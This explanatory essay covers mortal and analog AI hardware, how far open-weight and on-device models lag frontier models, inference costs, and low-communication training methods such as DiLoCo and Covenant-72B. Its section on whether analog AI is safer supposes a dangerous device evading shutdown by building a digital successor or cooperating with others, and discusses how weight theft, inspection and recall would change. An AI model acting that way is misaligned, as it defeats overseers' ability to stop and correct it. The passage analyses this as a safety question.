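In his 2023 essay *Mortal Komputation*, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár examined the reasoning as an argument for superhuman AI. The ability to share weights is not enough to support that conclusion, because it determines how fast knowledge spreads between copies, but not how much each copy learns from an example. A thousand copies that read everything people have written would know more than any one person, but they might discover little that nobody knew before.

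Hinton's own comparison with the brain raises a similar doubt. The largest language models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples, while a person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for only about two billion seconds. Hinton told Mounk that backpropagation is good at squeezing a lot of experience into relatively few connections. The brain has to learn from little experience using many connections, and may use a different method that does this faster.

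Hinton argues that AI can address the shortage of data by producing its own. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and a language model can look for contradictions among its beliefs and correct them. If this works widely, copying becomes even more valuable, because each copy can explore a different problem and share what it finds. Hinton's conclusion therefore depends on both fast sharing and a supply of useful new experience, but mortal computation explains only the fast sharing.

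*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that human-level general AI may need hardware it cannot be separated from. It links intelligent behaviour to an organism's efforts to stay alive. That link may help explain why animals are intelligent, but the leading AI models have become steadily more capable on ordinary digital chips.

### Would analog AI be safer?

If Hinton's premises are right, analog AI might also be safer, although he does not claim this in his lecture abstract. Analog devices that learned in place could not combine what they had learned by averaging weights. A dangerous one could not copy itself onto other machines, so people could stop it by destroying a single device.

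This protection would be limited. The devices could still cooperate by exchanging messages, and one that could write software might build a digital successor. Better energy efficiency could also create a risk. In *Hinton*, a discussion of Hinton's idea on the forum LessWrong, the user the gears to ascension (2023) suggested that such chips might exceed human intelligence per watt sooner than conventional ones.

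The historian of technology George Dyson worries that analog systems would be harder to control. In *The Third Law* (2019), he argues that people keep control of digital computers as long as they write the programs. An analog system has no program. Its knowledge lies in how its parts connect, and it can learn to control its surroundings. Dyson adds that people can build a working brain without understanding it, and concludes that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth."

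Dyson's contrast does not fit today's AI well. Programmers write the code that trains a digital neural network, but they do not choose its weights and often can't explain them. Dyson also uses "analog" broadly. The essay's examples include traffic maps and social networks, which run on digital computers but behave as a whole in ways that nobody programmed. The warning therefore applies to large learning systems, whether digital or analog. Analog systems pose an additional practical problem because researchers could not copy one exactly and experiment on the copy.

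### Which kind is being built?

A model can run on an analog chip and still have weights that can be copied. The chips from IBM, Mythic, EnCharge and TetraMem described earlier run weights that developers can train elsewhere and store as digital files. If such a chip fails, its owner can load the file onto another, and a thief with the file could do the same. Researchers also trained the oscillator and p-bit models on conventional computers.

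On some chips, a model might be only partly copyable. A developer could load standard weights and then let each device make small adjustments for its own flaws. If a device failed, its adjustments would be lost, but a replacement could start from the same standard weights and make its own.

Only devices that do most of their learning in place would be mortal in Hinton's sense, and so far these are small laboratory circuits. Even their weights may be possible to copy approximately. The gears to ascension suggests scanning a chip to make a rough copy and then correcting it by distillation. The corrected copy might be close enough for many purposes.

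Cost is a major obstacle to selling mortal devices, because each one would have to be trained separately, while a company can train a digital model once and copy it a million times. If a digital training run uses 10 gigawatt-hours and the model is copied a million times, training uses 10 kilowatt-hours per copy. A 30-watt analog device would use that much in two weeks, so it would have to finish learning by then to match the digital model's training energy per copy. It could train for longer and still use less energy overall if it saved enough in use.

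### Theft, backup, inspection and recall

Uncopyable weights would make theft slower and more visible. A digital model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Without a useful file to copy, a thief would have to steal the device or query it enough times to train an imitation. The imitation could be digital, and therefore easy to copy. Limiting each user's queries would make imitation harder, as it does for digital models.

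Models would be much harder to back up. The owner of a digital model can save a copy of its weights, but the owner of a mortal device would have to train a second device to imitate it, and keep training the second as the first learned. The two would never match exactly. Mistakes would also be difficult to undo. If a digital model learns something harmful, its developer can restore an earlier version of the weights, but a mortal device has no saved version to restore.

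Inspectors would also lose some of their best methods. With a digital model, they can run the same input repeatedly, change one internal value and see exactly what difference it makes. They can also give copies to several laboratories. In an analog device, noise would change the results from one run to the next, and learning might change the device during the test. Inspectors could measure every resistor in a 32-element circuit, but measuring billions of elements would take a great deal of extra wiring. Each device would also have learned differently, so a safety test passed by one would not show that another was safe.

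If a model's weights could not be copied, the model would be easier to remove from use but harder to correct. Once people have downloaded a digital model's weights, its developer can't get every copy back, whereas a manufacturer could collect or destroy mortal devices one by one. However, a digital developer can send the same corrected weights to every user overnight, while each mortal device would need retraining, and the manufacturer would have to check whether the correction had worked on each one.

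## How close do models on phones and personal computers come to those in data centres?

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, onto a machine with enough memory. The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than a phone or personal computer has, so most people who run AI at home use smaller ones. In 2025, the best of these smaller models matched scores that frontier models had reached about 6 to 12 months earlier. But those scores come mostly from short questions. Devices fall further behind on long tasks, largely because their memory is limited.

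### The best models for one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with open-weight models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card. The card was Nvidia's best at the time, first the RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes of memory, and then the RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes and a price under $2,500.

To find the largest model that would fit, the researchers added up everything the card has to hold. They allowed 0.54 bytes per weight, which is typical of 4-bit quantization, plus a key-value cache for 8,000 tokens of text and some working space. For a model with 27 billion weights, in gibibytes (GiB, about 1.07 gigabytes each), the total is

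13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB

which just fits on the RTX 4090. The limit for the RTX 5090 is about 40 billion weights.

They then fitted one trend line to the best scores of models under these limits and another to the best scores of frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks, including the next two | 6.3 months |
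| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. By then xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model, scored 87%. On LM Arena, the best small model that month, a version of Qwen3 30B, had 1,382 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,458. Under LM Arena's Elo rating system, that 76-point lead means people would prefer Gemini's answer about 61% of the time.

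Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The lag was longest on LM Arena, where people ask their own questions. Some scores are also suspiciously uneven. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B got 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where Claude got 77%. Tuning could explain this, but so could the limited number of facts that a model with 4 billion weights can store.

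The scores came from published evaluations rather than tests on the cards, so they may not reflect any accuracy lost by reducing the weights to 4 bits. The size limits also assume fairly short texts. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, average 20,000 tokens of output. Epoch AI estimates that the cache would grow to 15 GiB at that length, which would leave room on an RTX 5090 for about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion.

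Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any frontier capability would probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", which would complicate oversight. The study supports this conclusion for question answering, but none of its four measures tests whether a model can work alone for hours.

### Open-weight models of any size

Open-weight models come closer to the frontier without the size limit. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have been an average of four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months.

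The lag depends on what the tests measure. In hacking and other cyber skills, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. It finds a lag of four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight whose questions are private. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so this difference supports Epoch AI's warning. But the private benchmarks may test harder skills, in which case tuning would explain only part of the difference.

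One release can change the gap between open and closed models a great deal. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, calculates from the Artificial Analysis index that DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap on record. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was at its smallest around that time. By yaroslavvb's measure, the more recent GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

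Few people can run the most capable open models at home. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes a hypothetical deployment of Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch's index, on racks of 72 data-centre chips. The model has about a trillion weights, which would fill the memory of sixteen RTX 5090 gaming cards even at 4 bits per weight. A university or company that can rent a server may therefore be only a few months behind the frontier, while someone with one gaming card is further behind.

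### Newer figures for cards and phones

More recent evidence for home computers is mostly forecasts. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, roughly 18 months after GLM-5.2 itself. GLM-5.2 took 3.4 months to match GPT-5.4, so home computers would be about 21 months behind the leading closed models. That lag is much longer than the 2025 study found, although Osman called his forecast conservative.

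The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 23 months earlier. The comparison uses HumanEval, a set of short programming problems from 2021. Many newer models do well on it, so matching scores are weak evidence that the two models are equally good at other things. Tunguz also estimates that models on laptops are three to four months behind those in data centres. That is probably too optimistic, because Epoch AI found a longer lag even for models running on a powerful gaming graphics card.

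### How memory limits speed

A model that fits on a device may still be slow, because memory bandwidth limits how fast it can write. For a single user,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes, and one with 32 billion takes up 16. The last row of the table is for a data-centre chip with eight of the memory stacks that Ma and Patterson describe.

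| Hardware | Bandwidth | Model, at 4 bits | Limit for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 70 GB/s | 8 billion weights | about 17 tokens per second |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 32 billion weights | 112 tokens per second |
| Data-centre chip | 13,104 GB/s | 32 billion weights | 819 tokens per second |

Actual speeds are lower, partly because the chip also has to read the key-value cache. If the 32-billion-weight model had a full cache of the size Epoch AI assumed, the RTX 5090 would read about 23 gigabytes per token instead of 16, and its limit would fall to 78 tokens per second.

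People read roughly five tokens per second, so even the phone is fast enough for ordinary chat. It is much less suitable for reasoning models, because at these limits 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take 19 minutes on the phone, compared with three minutes on the gaming card.

Some models avoid part of this problem by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion at a time. At 4 bits per weight, the phone would read about 1.5 gigabytes per token and could generate up to 47 tokens per second. However, the next token may need different weights, so all 30 billion have to stay in memory, where they take up about 15 gigabytes, more than most phones can spare. Models of this kind therefore suit a device with plenty of slow memory better than one with a small amount of fast memory. Epoch AI notes that they also usually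 perform worse than conventional models with the same total number of weights.

### Why tokens cost less in a data centre

A data centre can batch requests from many users, so that a chip generates a token for each of them every time it reads the model's weights. This makes the model's matrix multiplications more efficient, as Tom's Hardware explains.

Suppose an H100, which can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, runs a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights. Each user has a cache of 1 gigabyte, about what LLaMA-3 8B needs for 8,000 tokens. With one user, the chip reads 8 + 1 = 9 gigabytes for each token and can write 372 tokens per second. With 32 users, it reads the weights once and all 32 caches, or 8 + 32 = 40 gigabytes, to write one token for each user. Each user gets at most 84 tokens per second, but the chip writes about 2,680 in total, 7.2 times as many as with one user. If the chip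 costs the same per hour either way, each token costs about a seventh as much.

Users in a batch share the model's weights, so serving 32 users at once would cut the cost per token by a factor of 32 if there were no caches. But each conversation needs its own cache, which grows with the conversation and reduces the benefit of batching.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 on MLPerf, an industry benchmark.

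| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | First token arrives within (90% of requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

The busier setting produced 61 times as many tokens, but each user got them at a fifth of the speed and might wait several seconds for the first one. Epoch AI's compute-crunch analysis assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second. An operator would therefore probably choose a setting between the two, with a smaller saving.

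A personal device usually serves one user and sits idle for most of the day. A $2,500 graphics card that generates 112 tokens per second for an hour a day will produce about 440 million tokens in three years, at a cost of $5.66 per million for the card alone. Running it day and night would cut that to 24 cents, but few people have enough work for that. For someone who already owns the card for games, the only extra cost is electricity.

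### Why FLOP per second is a poor guide

FLOP per second, which buyers often use to compare AI chips, is a poor guide to how fast a chip generates text if it spends most of its time waiting for memory. In the H100 example above, generating one token for one user takes about 16 billion operations, which the H100 could finish in less than a hundredth of the time it takes to read the weights.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. The index compares data-centre chips by how much work they can do for users, accounting for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies, it gives Nvidia's GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for AI agents, although the GB300 has only 2.5 times as many 8-bit FLOP per second. Comparing FLOP alone would therefore understate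 the improvement by a factor of about ten.

Links between chips account for part of this gain. The GB300 comes in racks that connect 72 chips, while the B300 uses the same generation of silicon in groups of eight. Epoch AI estimates that each chip in the larger group has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in the smaller group. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a larger difference that the research firm SemiAnalysis measured with an older chip, the B200. Running DeepSeek R1, each chip generated 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack.

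DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, so it has to be spread over several chips. In a rack of 72 chips, each chip holds a smaller part of the model and reads less at every step. This also leaves more memory for users' caches, so the rack can batch more requests.

Software also affects how fast a chip runs a model. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on the same model between February and May 2026, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program.

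Li's index covers data-centre chips, but the same reasoning applies to devices. Gaming cards and phones lack fast links to dozens of other chips, so their FLOP per second overstates how much of a data centre's work they could take over. They compare better when one person runs a small model. An RTX 5090 has slightly more than half the memory bandwidth of an H100, so it can generate text at about half the speed, for a small fraction of the price.

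### How many requests could a device answer?

Many requests do not need a frontier model. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a study led by researchers at Stanford University, found that small models running on local hardware could accurately answer 88.7% of real chat and reasoning queries that consisted of one question and one answer.

The study's main measure is a model's accuracy divided by the power it uses:

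intelligence per watt = accuracy / power in watts

By this measure, local AI improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 because both models and chips got better. Data-centre systems were still about 1.5 times as efficient as local chips.

The ratio of accuracy to power can be misleading on its own. A model that is right 40% of the time at 10 watts scores five times as high as one that is right 80% of the time at 100 watts, but most people would rather have the second model's answers. The ratio also doesn't account for time. A laptop that draws 20 watts for a minute uses 1,200 joules, twice as much energy as a server that draws 200 watts for three seconds.

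Even if devices could handle 88.7% of requests, they might take over a smaller share of AI's computing, because the remaining requests are harder and may need much longer answers. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If devices handled 88.7% of requests and each of the others used 15 times as many tokens, data centres would still handle about two-thirds of all tokens.

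### What devices do well and badly

Running a model locally has several advantages. The user's text can stay on the device, which matters for medical records or a company's unpublished plans, although an app can still send the text elsewhere. The model also works on a plane, in a mine or during a network failure. A short request doesn't have to cross a network or wait behind other users, as it might on a busy server like the one in the MLPerf test.

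Long agent tasks are much harder to run locally. An agent repeatedly reads files or web pages, uses tools and decides what to do next. Koparkar explains that each step adds to the text the model has to process in the next one. Epoch AI's modelling assumes agent requests have 25,000 to 128,000 tokens of input. At 128,000 tokens, LLaMA-3 8B's cache would take up 17.2 gigabytes, more than four times the size of its weights stored at 4 bits. Shrinking the cache helps, but it may reduce accuracy.

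FLOP per second matters when the model reads a long input, because the chip can process many tokens in parallel. Reading 128,000 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, not counting attention. A phone chip that sustained 10 trillion operations per second would need more than three minutes before the model could produce its first word.

A device can save the cache between steps so that it does not have to read everything again. Data centres do the same and have more room for it. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which an eight-chip server handled 512 coding sessions at once. When the server kept its caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its work reading inputs was on text it had already processed. Adding shared storage for the caches raised its output 3.7-fold. A laptop could save caches on its own drive, but it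 would gain less if the drive was slow.

Small differences in ability also add up over a long task. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model with 99.5% accuracy per step finishes 78% of the time, while a model with 98% accuracy finishes 36% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which narrows the difference, but a gap in ability that hardly matters in chat can still make an agent much less useful.

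Battery life is another limit. Reading 4 gigabytes of weights for each token takes about 0.13 joules at the 4 picojoules per bit that Chen and colleagues assume for data-centre memory. At 17 tokens per second, that is about 2.2 watts, not counting the processor. If the whole phone draws 5 watts and has a 15-watt-hour battery, it could generate text for three hours on one charge. The 20,000-token reasoning task would use about a tenth of the battery, and the phone might slow down to avoid overheating.

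A model with 8 billion weights would take up half the memory of a phone with 8 gigabytes, leaving less for other apps. Manufacturers could fit more memory, but they would have to pay for it in every device, whether or not its owner uses AI. They also compete with data centres for memory from the same few makers, and this demand from data centres pushed prices up sharply in late 2025. However, smaller models keep getting better, so the same memory can hold a more capable model each year.

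### Sending the hard requests to the cloud

Hybrid systems run a small model on the device and send harder requests to a larger one in a data centre. Apple Intelligence, which Apple introduced in 2024 for newer iPhones, iPads and Macs, works this way. Apple's 2025 technical report describes an on-device model with about 3 billion weights, most of them stored at 2 bits each. Those weights would take up about 0.75 gigabytes, so a phone with 70 GB/s of memory bandwidth could generate up to 93 tokens per second. The device can send requests that need a larger model to Private Cloud Compute, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple says these servers delete a user's data after answering, and it lets outside researchers inspect the servers' software.

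A hybrid system has to predict which requests are too hard for the small model on the device. Suppose the device could answer 89 out of 100 requests correctly, and the system sends 10% of both the easy and the hard requests to the wrong place. About 10 of the 11 hard requests would go to the cloud, and the device would get the other one wrong. About 9 of the 89 easy requests would also go to the cloud, for a total of about 19. Sending more requests to the cloud would catch more of the hard ones, but it would cost more and expose more of the user's data.

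Besides difficulty, the system can consider privacy and connectivity. It might keep a question about the user's health on the device even if the larger model would answer it better, or use the small model for everything when there is no connection. For a long agent task, the device could search private files and send only the relevant passages to the cloud. This would protect most of the files, but the relevant passages may be the most sensitive.

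## Can frontier models be trained without one giant data centre?

Training a model is harder to spread over many places than running one. A phone in one city and a server in another can answer different requests without communicating, but during training all the chips adjust the same weights and have to communicate constantly to keep them in sync. Developers have therefore packed their chips as close together as they can. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train with far less communication, which could help a company train a model across several of its own sites, or help volunteers train one together over the internet.

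### Why the chips need fast links

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds one copy of the model and learns from different documents, like the identical copies in Hinton's example. The group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight. At every step, the groups average their gradients before they change the weights. Engineers also divide large models among several chips, by layer or by matrix, which adds communication.

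Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how steeply link speeds fall with distance. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens. An internet connection typically carries hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth of the speed between servers in the same data centre.

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and each number in the gradient takes two bytes. One exchange sends 16 gigabytes, or 128 gigabits. At 100 megabits per second that takes 1,280 seconds, about 21 minutes. At 50 gigabytes per second, inside a data centre, it takes a third of a second. If each step needs 10 seconds of computing and the run has 100,000 steps, the slow connection gives these totals:

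| Sites exchange updates | Exchanges | Computing | Communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 100,000 | 11.6 days | 4.1 years |
| After every 500 steps | 200 | 11.6 days | 3 days |

So the frequency of exchange decides whether anyone could train this model over the internet at all. (The usual method of averaging moves about twice as much data, which would double the last column.)

Working in step also means that one failed chip holds up all the others. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

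### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known way to exchange updates less often. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". Every site starts a round with the same weights and then trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. At the end of the round, the sites average their changes, and a second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared weights:

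Δₜ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θₜ − θᵢ)

θₜ₊₁ = OuterOpt(θₜ, Δₜ)

Here θₜ is the set of shared weights at the start of round t, θᵢ is site i's version after its H steps, and k is the number of sites. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 1.20 and 1.10. The differences are −0.20 and −0.10, so their average, Δ, is −0.15. The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ and gets 1.15, the plain average. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds. A weight that has been rising for several rounds therefore moves further than the average.

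*DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models* tested eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps, using a model with 150 million weights. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The DiLoCo method reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for eight workers that exchanged gradients at every step and 16.23 for one worker alone. One worker that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but needed eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50. The method also worked when each worker trained on a different kind of text.

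The largest model in these tests had only 400 million weights, and later work found that training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites a study in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre, though nobody has tested DiLoCo with anywhere near that many.

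DiLoCo reduces the total data sent, but the sites still send it all at once at the end of each round. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into pieces and sends them at different times while the chips keep computing. Developers can also send each number in fewer bits or send only the largest changes.

Two kinds of project use these methods. In distributed training, one owner links several of its own sites, often with private cables. In decentralised training, many owners contribute machines over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both, but the two face different obstacles and would probably benefit different groups.

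### One company with many sites

A company with enough money can buy faster links instead of using DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, which would need more power than any single location in the United States could easily supply. It places data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, which could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times as much as Grok 4's training run.

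Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion weights that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million steps, so each one can take at most 4.8 seconds. To slow the run by no more than 5%, the sites have to exchange gradients in about a quarter of a second. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel through the whole network, and the rest depends on bandwidth. At 16 bits per weight and 6 petabits per second,

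72 × 10¹² × 16 / (6 × 10¹⁵) = 0.19 seconds

for a total of about 0.22 seconds. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But the fibre would cost only about $290 million and the switches $120 million, which together add less than 1% to the cost of constructing the data centres.

This is a calculation, not a construction plan. Epoch AI doubts that these plants could spare so much power, and a network across many states would need a lot of permits. But even if the network cost ten times as much, it would add less than 5% to construction costs, which are themselves lower than the cost of the chips. Assuming an exchange after every step is also deliberately demanding, since much of a real run would go to work that is easier to divide, such as generating practice data.

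Companies have already begun to spread training across buildings and sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres. Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing "scale-across" networks to connect sites in different regions.

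Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before they split a training run across several. A single site has fewer links that can fail and can also run any future training method that needs more communication. Meta is still building this way. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits the first phase of a gigawatt-scale cluster with making Meta's recent Muse models possible.

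### Keeping a huge run going when chips fail

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, announced in April 2026, addresses hardware failures as well as limited bandwidth. It divides the chips into groups called learners, which each have their own copy of the model and never wait for one another. A central program running on ordinary processors collects one piece of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready, merges the changes and sends the result back. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since the last merge. If a learner fails, the rest continue, and when it returns it copies recent weights from a working one.

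Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the system spent 88% of its computing time on useful work under heavy failures, compared with 27% for conventional training. Both figures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails once a year on average. With that many chips, something fails every 26 seconds. The 27% also belongs to a method that stops all the chips whenever one fails. Google already had an "elastic" method, which pauses briefly and continues with the chips that still work. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, give results for all three:

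| Share of computing time that is useful | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, stops at each failure | 72% | 57% | 27% |
| Conventional, elastic | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners | 98% | 96% | 88% |

The fairer comparison is therefore 88% with 58%. At 88%, a training run would still finish the same work in about two-thirds of the time it would take at 58%. The result also depends on the failure rate, and the researchers chose a high one. Meta's 419 interruptions work out at about one per chip every six years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. The elastic method would then spend between 80% and 88% of the time on useful work, and Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage would be much smaller.

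The announcement also compares the bandwidth each method needs to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, which is 0.84 gigabits per second for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 for conventional training. These figures are simulated as well, for a model with 5 billion weights, eight data centres and one-second steps. Compression accounts for a factor of about four in the difference, since Decoupled DiLoCo sends 4-bit numbers here. At 16 bits it would need 3.3 gigabits per second, still 60 times less than conventional training.

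Google DeepMind also trained a real model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distance. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a conventional run across regions would first reserve much more bandwidth. The run still shows that ordinary connections between data centres are enough for a model of this size. In separate tests with simulated failures, Decoupled DiLoCo's models averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models. All these models are small by frontier standards.

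For a large company, Decoupled DiLoCo's most valuable feature may be that it can use chips that would otherwise sit idle. In one experiment, the researchers doubled the number of learners for part of a run, as if borrowing machines that were free at night. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the usual time. Conventional training did not speed up, because it lost too much time bringing in the new machines and exchanging gradients over longer distances. Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine two generations of Google's TPUs in one run, so a company could keep using old chips alongside new ones.

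### Volunteers on the internet

Volunteers can't link their computers with petabit cables, and Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, exchanging full gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take eight days per step and 5,000 years for the whole run. Volunteers also own different chips, leave without warning and may cheat.

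In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times less than frontier models such as Grok 4. But the compute used in these projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years (log 1,000 / log 4 ≈ 5). Epoch AI estimates five and a half.

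Epoch AI doubts that the faster growth can last that long. It considers bandwidth a solvable problem, so its estimate depends on how many chips these networks could attract. It uses two earlier projects as guides. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network runs on about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

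The range is wide because people contributed machines to the two projects for different reasons. Folding@home relied mainly on goodwill, while Bitcoin pays its miners. To reach the upper end, a training network would also need to pay its contributors, either with income from the finished model or with money from investors willing to wait for that income.

Decentralised training runs have grown since then. Consilience 40B took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, later trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule, or about two-thirds more. They describe it as the largest run of its kind, but it used only about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, which was released eight months earlier.

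Each Covenant participant trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then spent 70 seconds on communication. Heavy compression kept the exchange short. From every block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

4,096 × 32 / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

This made each update 146 times smaller than the full list of 32-bit numbers, or about 2 gigabytes instead of 288. Participants saved most of what they left out and added it to later updates, so small changes that were consistently in the same direction added up and were eventually sent.

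Anyone with suitable machines could join, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. To catch cheats, a validator tested whether a participant's update improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether the update helped more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, as it should if the participant had done the work.

Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Training over the internet can therefore produce a model comparable to LLaMA-2-70B, but LLaMA-2 came out in 2023 and was not at the frontier even then.

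The project looks more like a federation of small data centres than a crowd of volunteers with home computers. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and no more than 20 participants contributed to any one round.

Avraham and colleagues came closer to the popular idea by training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The training run covered 500 billion tokens over 40 days in 2026. DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which is too large for most home computers. The Agora system instead divides the model's layers into seven stages and gives each machine one stage. A separate program sends each batch of text through one machine per stage, avoiding machines that have failed. The machines compress the signals between stages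 about a hundredfold, and machines with the same stage average a small fraction of their weights in the background.

This layout suits large models because making a model's layers twice as wide doubles the signals sent between stages but quadruples the computing within them. Agora kept training as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and it produced 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data centre with H100s. But the whole run took only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4 took nearly 20,000 times as much. The company behind Agora, Pluralis Research, also kept central control by deciding which machines could join and running the services that saved the model.

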